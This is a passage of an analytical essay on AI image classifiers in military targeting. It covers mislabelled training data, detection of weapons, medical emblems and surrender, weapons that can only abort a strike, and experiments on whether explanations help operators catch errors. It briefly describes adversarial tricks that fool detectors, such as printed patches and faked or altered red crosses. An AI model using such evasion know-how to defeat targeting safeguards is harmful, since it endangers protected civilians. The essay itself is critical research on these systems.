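To train a classifier on status, someone has to decide the status of every person in the training images. The American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows how badly people can misjudge status. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 article on the legal website Just Security, recounts that the strike killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military believed the jugs were explosives. An annotator who would probably have labelled the video "fighter" that afternoon would have labelled the same video "civilian" after the investigation.

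Mistakes like this are common enough to matter for training. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority. People missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants, often because they read hostile intent into ordinary behaviour.

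If nobody catches such an error, it enters the training set as a correct label, and it can also enter the test set. Suppose the same analysts label both sets and 5% of their "fighter" labels are wrong. A network that reproduces every label will score 100%, even though one in twenty of the people it labels as fighters is not a fighter. An explanation can't reveal this, because the network has accurately learned the analysts' labels.

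*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting a large set of images of combatants and non-combatants from internet videos, films and video games, with equal shares of day and night scenes. Labels for video game images are certain because a programmer decided which figures were surrendering. But a network trained on these images learns how game designers imagine surrender, and frightened people may not behave that way.

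### A rifle, a crutch or a camera

Recognising weapons is the best developed of these tasks. *ArmFormer* (2025) describes a network that outlines weapons in images, trained and tested on 8,097 pictures from Google's Open Images collection and a database of firearms in films. The categories are handgun, revolver, rifle, knife and human. There is no category for crutches, shovels or lengths of pipe, so a good score wouldn't show how often the network mistakes them for rifles. The developers also removed background clutter from the pictures, which may discourage the network from relying on the background, a shortcut found in radar images, but makes the pictures less like real scenes such as a street at dusk.

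Finding a rifle in an image doesn't establish who has it, since it may be leaning against a wall behind someone. *Localizing Firearm Carriers by Identifying Human-Object Pairs* (2020) pairs each person with each gun and trains a network on labels that mark whether that person is carrying that gun. This is an improvement for an operator, but it still identifies only who is holding a gun.

A herder, like the night watchman mentioned earlier, may carry a rifle without being a lawful target. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment, discussed later, in which cadets were told that civilians in the area carried weapons and that a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. The cadets could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

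Some developers have ignored the difference between carrying a gun and being a terrorist. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) presents a robot and drone whose operator watches through a headset. The software draws a red box around anyone with a gun, labels them a probable terrorist and displays a percentage as the probability that the label is correct. It treats anyone without a gun as a civilian and puts their probability of being a terrorist near zero. The percentage can at best measure how confident the network is that it sees an armed person. A heatmap over the gun would accurately show what the network detected, but it would also make the "terrorist" label look better founded than it is.

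Even weapons can be hard for vision software to recognise. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023), a poster on a pilot study, found that the software fails in some cases when soldiers paint their weapons in unusual colours. This is a realistic case, since the US Army has issued instructions for painting rifles in camouflage colours.

### Medics and the red cross

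The emblems on ambulances and field hospitals should be the easiest cue, because people designed them to be recognised. Devitt and colleagues ran a standard detection network, Faster R-CNN, on video of a mobile military hospital. It drew boxes around tents and trucks, and around the red crosses on them. A simple rule then treats a cross as being on a tent if the cross's box lies inside the tent's box. An operator can check that explanation by looking at the picture. The published images of successes show that the method can work, but not how often it fails.

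Failures are likely under the conditions of real attacks. Devitt and colleagues describe attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen whose locations the attacking forces already had, and note that darkness, dust and cloud can hide an emblem. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, explained for the Red Cross that a thermal camera measures differences in temperature, not colour. If the red and white paint are equally warm, the cross can disappear from the image. A heatmap of that image would have no cross to highlight, and the operator might conclude that the building had none.

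Medics may also use the same vehicles as fighting units. Hinck and colleagues show two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that differ mainly in a few small emblems. They also describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets by itself and attacks an object that meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. An armoured ambulance on the same chassis as a troop carrier could meet all three.

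One proposal for hospitals is an electronic emblem. A radar beacon would announce the protected site, the weapon would look up the location in a database and exchange signals with a radio tag there, and the attack would stop once the tag replied. The beacon might give up to 30 seconds' notice of a missile. A medic on foot can't carry a radar beacon, so the weapon would have to recognise the medic from images. The Red Cross's own "digital emblem" doesn't help a camera do this, since Swissinfo describes it as a digital signature that identifies protected online infrastructure.

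Just Security's article reports that the US Department of Defense has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It also suggests that emblems are missing from military training data or treated as background noise. This is an inference, since armies keep the data secret, but it is plausible given Devitt's (2022) argument that software won't prioritise finding protected objects if engineers spend most of their time categorising military targets and little on protected objects. The Just Security article proposes a pass/fail test in which a system must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. A reviewer could run this test without understanding the network.

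At least one company, Athena AI, sells software for this purpose. According to the Australian engineering magazine *create*, the software identifies surrendered troops, civilians and hospitals so that soldiers know not to target them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* reports that Australian air controllers have used it in "dynamic targeting scenarios". There appears to be no public test of how often the software gets any of these categories wrong.

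### Surrendering and wounded fighters

DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* explains that both 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions forbid attacks on people who have expressed an intention to surrender. Under one proposed legal test, the person must do something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight, the opposing force must reasonably be able to discern this in the circumstances, and the person must submit unconditionally to that force's authority.

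The middle part is difficult to label in images because it depends on what the attacker can see as well as what the fighter does. Raised hands that are clear through a good camera at 200 metres may be invisible through a poor one at 2,000. The same gesture could therefore need different labels in two recordings of the same moment.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that recognising surrender is hard for robots, beginning with perception. The closest publicly described technology comes from hobby-style drone control. *Pose2Drone* (2021) presents a drone that obeys arm gestures, including both arms raised. Software finds the person's joints in each frame, measures the angles between them, and sends a command only after recognising the same gesture over a set number of frames. The method requires both arms to be visible.

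Requiring a gesture to be recognised in several consecutive frames prevents accidental commands but also causes misses. Suppose a system recognises raised arms in 95% of frames, requires ten in a row, and makes errors independently. It will succeed in only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of ten-frame stretches. Someone directing a hobby drone can hold the pose longer, but a person surrendering to an armed drone may not have time, may have only one usable arm, or may be holding up a wounded friend.

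Devitt and colleagues also show images from Australian trials on surrender, in which a classifier identifies a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind their head, and two people with their hands in the air, away from a rifle. They suggest tracking the sequence in which a person holds a gun, discards it and raises both hands. The sequence is better evidence than any single frame, provided that the camera recorded it from the start, because a drone that arrived ten seconds late would record only people with raised hands near a gun.

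A badly wounded fighter may make no gesture. Hinck and colleagues collected drone images of soldiers just before drones dropped explosives on them. Some of the soldiers were wounded or giving first aid, while others were hiding or waiting in ambush. A person lying still beside a rifle could be wounded, hiding or waiting to attack. Hinck and colleagues propose combining posture with body temperature, injuries and the course of the battle, but much of this information is not in the image. No public test appears to measure how often software can tell a wounded fighter from one taking cover, or a person surrendering from one raising both arms for another reason.

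They also consider avoiding the visual problem by putting a radio tag on every portable weapon in the world, so that an attacking system could treat anyone without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that every manufacturer would have to take part and owners would have to retrofit all existing weapons. A fighter could presumably remove the tag, and the herder with a tagged rifle would look like a soldier to the system.

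### Weapons that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed using AI only to detect reasons not to strike. Under this "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, people choose the target as before, and the weapon carries a classifier that detects things such as a red cross, a protected site, a sign of surrender or people who are out of action. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, the weapon does not carry out the order, follows a preset safe course and logs what happened. The alternative, which they call maximally-just AI, would have to determine everything the law and ethics permit, including whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. They think this would introduce more fatal errors.

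MinAI's decisions are unusually easy to explain. A log entry such as "Aborted: red cross on tent" identifies a visible cue that has legal importance. An investigator can compare the entry with the image and judge fairly quickly whether aborting was correct.

An enemy could exploit this safeguard by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is illegal, that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* signs, so planners who know about a false cross can account for it in advance. This protects the attacker from being tricked, but it weakens the safeguard. If planners wrongly believe that a real hospital is a disguised command post, they will expect the cross, and the weapon will attack.

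An enemy might also alter an emblem so that software can't read it. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs with marks that looked like wear, and a classifier read every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Galliott and Scholz cite another team that got no errors with a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. They doubt that anyone could devise a trick that works at all angles, distances and light levels. But in 2019, Belgian researchers hid people from a widely used detector by having them hold up a printed patch.

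Devitt and colleagues, including Scholz, defend the idea as a safety net that takes nothing away from what a human would do. It would occasionally abort an attack on a lawful target, but they expect this to be infrequent. Operators may check less carefully once they have the software, though a rough calculation suggests that they would have to relax a great deal before it did harm. Suppose an operator alone spots 80 of every 100 protected sites, and the software catches 70% of those the operator misses. Together they catch 94. If the operator spots only 50, they still catch 85. The pair does worse than the careful operator alone only if the operator spots fewer than about 33. The weak point in this calculation is the fixed 70%, because dust or a thermal camera may hide the same emblems from both the operator and the software.

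A bigger limitation is that most civilians display no emblem and make no gesture. The person with a crutch in the street at dusk gives MinAI nothing to detect, so the strike would go ahead. The law, by contrast, presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Hinck and colleagues come closer to the law, since they want systems to recognise combatants and treat everyone else as protected. But that brings back the hard classification problem that MinAI avoids.

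Devitt reports a more promising use of similar technology, warning operators that someone has entered the target area since the last check or that the scene no longer matches the estimate of civilian harm. Software can detect that six people are now present instead of two without classifying any of them.

### Children and people with disabilities

Before software can classify or count people, it has to find them, and it may find some less reliably than others. In 2023, researchers at King's College London, Peking University and other institutions reported tests of eight pedestrian detectors on street images, as part of research on driverless cars. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Children's smaller size may be part of the reason. If an adult 1.75 metres tall is 40 pixels high in an image, a child of 1.10 metres at the same distance is about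 25.

The figure comes from street-level cameras and may not apply to drones. Still, a similar gap in a targeting system would be dangerous, and explanations couldn't fix it. If the detector draws no box around a child, the estimate of civilian harm omits the child, and the operator gets an apparently sound explanation for the adult standing beside the child.

People with disabilities may look or move in ways the training data rarely includes. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, has described testing driverless-car software on a simulation of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In the simulation, the software drove into her. After its developers trained it on more images of wheelchair users, it did the same with greater confidence, presumably because most of the people in those images moved forwards. This is an anecdote with no error counts,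 but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that more data will help everyone. Similarly, a gesture-recognition method that needs two visible arms can't recognise the surrender of someone who has only one.

Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men and boys as combatants. The paper does not measure this effect, but a tester could check for it with the image edits described earlier, changing only the apparent sex or clothing of the figures.

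### What an explanation can and can't settle

A faithful explanation of how the system classified a person is therefore most useful when it shows that the system relied on an irrelevant or misread cue. The table gives examples for the dusk street.

| Cue the system relied on | Mistake the operator might catch | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Long object | It is a crutch | If it is a rifle, is the person a fighter or a guard? |
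| Clothing | Many local civilians dress this way | Does this person belong to the armed group? |
| Location | The person was flagged for being near the building | Are they there to fight, or do they live next door? |
| Lying still | The system treats anyone lying down as an ambusher | Is the person wounded or hiding? |

Answering the questions in the last column requires evidence from outside the explanation. In Kabul, for example, a perfect heatmap might have highlighted the containers going into the car, and an analyst who already believed they were explosives would have taken that as confirmation.

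### How many flagged people are fighters

As in the earlier example of the new town, errors matter more when fighters are rare. Suppose a system scans 10,000 people, of whom 200 are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. At these invented rates, the system would be right about 95% of people, which sounds good.

| | Fighters | Others | Total | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
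| People scanned | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |
| People flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 | 27% |
| Flags left after operators use explanations | 162 | 294 | 456 | 36% |

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged people are not fighters, because 5% of the very large group of non-fighters is more people than 90% of the small group of fighters. In the last row, explanations lead operators to reject 40% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones. This is a worthwhile improvement, since it removes 196 people who should never have been on the list, whereas rejecting the same number of flags at random would have left the share of fighters at 27%. But 294 of the 456 remaining flags are still wrong. To raise the share of fighters to 90% while rejecting the same 18 true flags, operators would have to reject about 96% of the false ones.

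If 2,000 of the 10,000 people were fighters instead, the same error rates would produce 1,800 true flags and 400 false ones, so 82% of the flagged people would be fighters before anyone looked at an explanation. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rightly complains that critics treat reliability as a simple measure, but a supplier who quotes a single accuracy figure makes the same mistake.

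Operators also see explanations only for the people the system flags. The other 9,330 include 20 fighters it missed and 9,310 people it correctly left alone, any of whom may be standing beside a target when the weapon lands. A tester can look for missed fighters by checking a random sample of unflagged people, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two. The sample would also leave out anyone the detector failed to notice, so the tester would have to count people by hand in the original video.

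## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

The rejection rates in the last example were hypothetical. To measure real rates, researchers have to show people a system's outputs, some of them wrong, with and without explanations, and record which outputs they reject.

Few researchers test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database of academic papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of these, setting aside 16 as off topic and finding no human study in another 109. The remaining 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study.

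The true share is probably higher, because a paper can describe a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated explanations with users, but they say even a tenfold undercount would only bring their own figure to 7%. Thirteen of the 128 studies didn't report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, which doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong output.

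### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, which helped gather the MSTAR radar images, tried to fill this gap early. Its Explainable AI programme ran research from 2017 to 2021 to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation to investigate some activity and needs to know why. Eleven teams built explanation methods and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the teams' tests of whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance.

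DARPA originally wanted every team to finish on one of two shared problems, but then let them work on a wide range of tasks. This made the research more varied but the results hard to compare. The US Naval Research Laboratory scored the designs of the user studies on criteria such as the choice of task, participants and analysis.

About 12,700 people took part, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision, according to DARPA slides on the National Academies' website. A key takeaway listed in the slides is that users prefer decisions that come with explanations. The slides also report that people trusted a self-driving system more when it accepted their advice than when it only explained itself. By the end, the programme's managers had concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that researchers still had no well-established way to measure whether an explanation works.

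### Trust, understanding, agreement and error detection

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Understanding is harder to define, but one test is whether the person can predict what the system will do. Agreement is how often the person accepts the system's outputs. Error detection means rejecting wrong outputs while still accepting right ones. One of these can rise while another falls, as a recent experiment on drone security illustrates.

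In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second also had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. A third could question a language model, which answered using the same material. Everyone audited the same 20 alerts, six of which were wrong. The researchers chose alerts for which the software's confidence did not indicate whether its verdict was right.

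| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the right decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate overall, but also much more likely to abandon a correct judgement for the software's wrong verdict. Both could happen because the software was usually right. Someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without checking them would have scored 70%, almost exactly the conversation group's score. The conversation group rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90), while trust was nearly equal.

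The experiment had only 57 participants, and some of the published test statistics look too large for a sample that size, so the averages deserve more weight than the significance levels. Still, participants audited alerts after the event, as reviewers do, so reviewers can lose independent judgement as well as people making decisions during an attack.

Explanations can also make people too suspicious. Labarta and colleagues showed 139 people photographs, each with its correct label and one explanation, and asked whether the classifier had got the answer right. The classifier was right half the time.

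| Explanation | Recognised right outputs | Recognised wrong outputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78% | 42% | 60% |
| SHAP | 34% | 78% | 56% |
| Confidence scores | 75% | 64% | 70% |

People who saw SHAP maps answered "wrong" about 72% of the time whether or not the classifier was right, so they caught most of its errors but also rejected most of its correct answers. People who saw Grad-CAM maps answered "right" about 68% of the time. Neither group did much better than guessing. The best explanation was the simplest, a list of the classifier's confidence in its top three answers. That is mildly encouraging for the 0.9 on the operator's screen, provided the score is still reliable where the system is being used. Participants had the advantage over operators of knowing the correct label, but unlike operators, they didn't know the classifier's answer.

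Understanding can also fail when the explanation is perfectly faithful. Baer and colleagues gave 200 people graphs of a wavering line, with a highlight over the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used. A peak in that part meant class A and a valley meant class B. The line had many similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the highlight to know which one counted. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right part. Participants practised on 20 graphs, with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more.

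Participants shown fully correct highlights predicted 69% of the answers. This fell to 63% when the highlights were 85% correct, though that difference is too uncertain to interpret. It fell to 54% at 70% correctness and 53% at 55%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 40% and 37% of participants in these last two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown correct highlights. An operator's feeling of having understood an explanation is therefore weak evidence that they have.

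Even among the 51 people with correct highlights, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and 11 of those 23 couldn't name the pattern they were apparently using. The task was abstract, and the simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment didn't measure error detection. It suggests that making heatmaps more faithful, the aim of most technical research, would not help many people understand the AI. Nobody knows where real explanation methods would fall on this scale of correctness.

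### Heatmaps in a factory and a hospital

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Forty-eight workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approved or rejected each one. All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

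The heatmaps made workers more accurate. Workers who had them followed 98.6% of the system's correct outputs, compared with 93.5% for the others, and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4%. They found 93% of the defects, compared with 82%. Both groups took about five seconds per image. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI would have done alone.

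The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists took about ten seconds per image with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But this time the gain came from following the system more often when it was right (82.1%, up from 72.4%). When it was wrong, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those without.

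The published accuracy of the two systems implies that each figure for wrong outputs rests on only five mistakes: two missed defects or lesions and three false alarms. The factory workers caught about 4.8 of the five mistakes instead of 4.3, and the radiologists about 2.5 instead of 2.9. The factory result was statistically significant, but five mistakes are a narrow sample of the ways a classifier can go wrong.

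The results probably differed because the workers had a faultless circuit board for comparison. When a heatmap marks a spot on a board, the worker can look at the same spot on the faultless one and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points finds a faint shadow that may or may not be a lesion, and has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with. The experiments weren't designed to test this possibility, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

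### Averages across many experiments

Many results that favour explanations come from comparing explained AI with no AI. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) pointed out that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In its experiment, people made better decisions when they saw an AI's prediction, but adding an explanation made no significant difference.

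Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, kept the two comparisons apart in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier experiments. It measures each effect as

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of accuracy

AI with explanations had a moderate effect of 0.52 compared with no help at all. The effect was 0.09 compared with the same AI without explanations, across 7,706 participants. The standard deviation in the drone experiment was about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 there would mean a difference of roughly one percentage point in accuracy.

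Even that estimate may be too high. In the studies with the soundest methods, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk of bias it was 0.28. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so a military buyer can't solve the problem by specifying one type of explanation.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and similarly found that giving people explanations made no significant difference to how well they and the AI performed together. This evidence is less direct than Haag's because it compares experiments that also differ in other respects.

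The results did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The researchers who ran it also asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. If so, an analyst who reads drone video well might gain from working with a classifier, while an operator who can't interpret a radar image is more like the people judging hotel reviews.

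Both meta-analyses measure overall performance, so the average effect could be near zero even if explanations help people follow correct outputs and hinder them in catching wrong ones, as happened with the radiologists.

### Something to check the explanation against

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers the most convincing account of this mixed record. It argues that explanations rarely make a person and an AI better together than either is alone, because most explanations don't help the person verify the AI's answer. A heatmap over a missing component does help, because the worker can see the gap, but the SHAP score of 0.45 for "location" in the dusk case doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

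Experiments on fact-checking fit this account. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and set out how they supported the AI's verdict or its uncertainty. Participants could also read the evidence themselves. Those who got these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than those who got none, whereas the high-level summaries in earlier studies had misled people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to report the same experiment, describes participants who caught mistakes by comparing the explanation with the evidence. One wrote that they could "spot errors in the AI's logic".

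The explanations avoided doing harm, which is a more modest success than helping people catch more errors. *Show me the evidence* warns that an explanation could still persuade people by quoting evidence selectively. The source list proposed for the dusk case has the same weakness if the software decides which sources to show.

When people have nothing to check an explanation against, they tend to accept it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased agreement with the AI whether or not it was correct. It also describes attempts to fix this by making people stop and think before accepting an answer. These reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the system. Similarly, the hypothetical operator who refuses twenty flags at random relies on the system less but is no better at telling which flags are wrong.

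Doctors can miss an AI's errors too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased AI with explanations. The explanations may not have caused the fall, since bad advice can lower accuracy by itself, but they didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, as people want explanations to do.

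Showing an alternative answer is another option, and it is easy to implement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Showing "civilian" as a second choice below "fighter" may therefore do little to help operators when "fighter" is wrong.

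*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports mixed results from three studies. In one, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. In comparisons between groups, explanations from a language model ranked last on one task for helping people recover from the AI's errors, though the differences were not significant. On another task, explanations ranked first for both agreement with the AI's right answers and recovery from its wrong ones. Whether explanations help can therefore depend on the task, so a supplier's result on one task is weak evidence about another.

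### From circuit boards to a street at dusk

None of these participants was deciding whether to attack anyone. Applying their results to the earlier example of a hundred flags, ninety right and ten wrong, gives a rough idea of what they would mean for targeting.

| If operators behaved like | Right flags approved | Wrong flags approved |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 84 of 90 | 1.4 of 10 |
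| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 89 of 90 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Radiologists, score only | 65 of 90 | 4.2 of 10 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 74 of 90 | 4.9 of 10 |

With the factory workers' rates, heatmaps would prevent about one wrongful attack per hundred flags. With the radiologists' rates, they would add 0.7 wrongful attacks per hundred flags, so the person with the crutch would be slightly more likely to die. But the radiologists would also make more correct decisions overall, and the share of approved flags that were wrong would stay at about 6%, so an army that tracked accuracy would record the heatmaps as an improvement. The calculation is crude because the systems' mistakes in both experiments included missed defects or lesions as well as false alarms, whereas every wrong flag is a false alarm.

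Targeting seems more like the X-ray task than the circuit-board task. An operator can sometimes check whether the highlighted object is a rifle, if the camera is close and the light is good. But when the figure is 40 pixels tall at dusk, the heatmap highlights only a smudge. The "fighter" label also depends on more than the object. Other claims are easier to check. An operator can check "this report is 11 weeks old" against the report's date and "the building is on the no-strike list" against the list.

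Heatmaps can help even when people have little time to decide. The factory workers benefited from them while spending about five seconds on each image. But the workers had a fixed total of 35 minutes, and the results exclude six of the original 56 because they didn't finish. Nobody varied the time limit to see when the benefit disappears. More elaborate explanations also take more time. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found some studies in which showing several explanations at once increased people's mental load, and some in which explanations slowed them down. An operator might be able to look at a heatmap in five seconds, but three minutes could be too short to have a linguist listen to an intercepted call.

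The share of wrong outputs also matters. The drone auditors faced errors in 30% of alerts, and Labarta and colleagues' participants faced them in half of the images. An operator whose system has been right all week may look less carefully. In the new town, where 68% of flags at 0.9 are wrong, the operator would have good reason to look carefully but might not know it.

The hardest condition to reproduce is the absence of a known answer. Every experiment here had a known answer, so the researchers could count errors. Participants in Baer and colleagues' study learned the AI's actual answer after each practice graph, and most still predicted poorly. The factory workers had an average of almost 14 years' experience, in a job where a faulty board can be tested. An operator who approves a strike on the person in the street may never find out what the long object was. Without that feedback, operators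 can't learn which explanations to distrust, and an army can't work out from its own strike records whether explanations are reducing its errors. It could test operators on recorded scenes where later evidence established who the people were, but those would all be investigated cases, which may not resemble the rest.

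## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Soldiers might use a system's advice better than factory workers or radiologists do, since they practise identifying threats and know the consequences of a mistake. But armies also train people to act quickly on the information they receive, which might make soldiers use the advice worse. Early research did little to settle this. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, an article on American troops and AI, describes studies of Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes as more descriptive than experimental. Teams in Israel, the United States and Australia have since run experiments in which military personnel received advice and then made decisions.

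### Approving strikes on a replica system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest of these studies. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve each simulated strike, with the intelligence behind it attributed to either an AI system or human analysts.

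Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no sign of automation bias, which legal and ethical scholars often assume will lead operators to approve a system's recommendations without scrutiny. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

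The abstract attributes the narrower gap to "explainable AI" features, but these seem to have been details about the intelligence rather than the model. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security post that reproduces the abstract, describes them as "three points of source data". A blog comment is weak evidence, though it fits Shereshevsky's phrase "more detailed information". In the dusk case, the equivalent would be the table of sources, which doesn't show how much each item affected the score.

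The published results concern how willing people were to approve strikes, not whether the source data helped them refuse the wrong ones. A change in willingness can mean different things. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and source data raises the number approved from 60 to 70. The figures below are invented.

| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Total approved |
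|---|---|---|---|
| Without source data | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 60 |
| With source data, if judgement improves | 68 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 70 |
| With source data, if people only become more willing | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70 |

An experiment that counts only approvals would record the same result for the last two rows, although one has 2 wrongful attacks and the other has 7. The abstract reports that the added features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but neither it nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the number of wrong recommendations that participants caught. The study is therefore good evidence that source data makes soldiers treat a machine more like a colleague, but not that it helps them notice when the machine is wrong.

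The finding about automation bias counts against the idea that people defer to a recommendation *because* a machine made it, but operators could still approve nearly everything from any source. If personnel approved 85% of strikes on an officer's word and 80% on a system's, for example, they would trust the system less and still approve most of what it proposed. The result therefore doesn't contradict reports that officers in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Another reader of the blog wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Participants also had nobody waiting for their next approval.

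Preferring an officer's word may also be sensible. An operator can ring an officer, ask how sure they are, and hold them responsible afterwards. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the results, predicted that gaps in accountability might push people towards human assessments. Whether this preference counts as algorithm aversion depends on whether the system's advice was right, which approval rates don't show.

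The source data appeared only in the second experiment, according to the reader who described it. If so, the evidence for its effect comes from comparing two experiments, which is weaker than evidence from one experiment in which a random half of the participants received the data. The gap could also have closed partly because people became warier of the human officers once they could see what the intelligence was based on. That might be the better outcome for an army worried about bad strikes in general.

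According to the same comment, being male, holding conservative political views and feeling vengeful towards the adversary all went with higher approval. The abstract confirms more generally that trust in the system varied with "individual predispositions". Two operators could therefore look at the same person, score and three sources and reach different decisions for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A better explanation of the model wouldn't fix that, but an army could detect it by giving the same recorded cases to many operators.

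### Aircraft at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Every picture had a right answer, so the researchers could count mistakes. The answer depended on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, each cadet classified ten more, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured.

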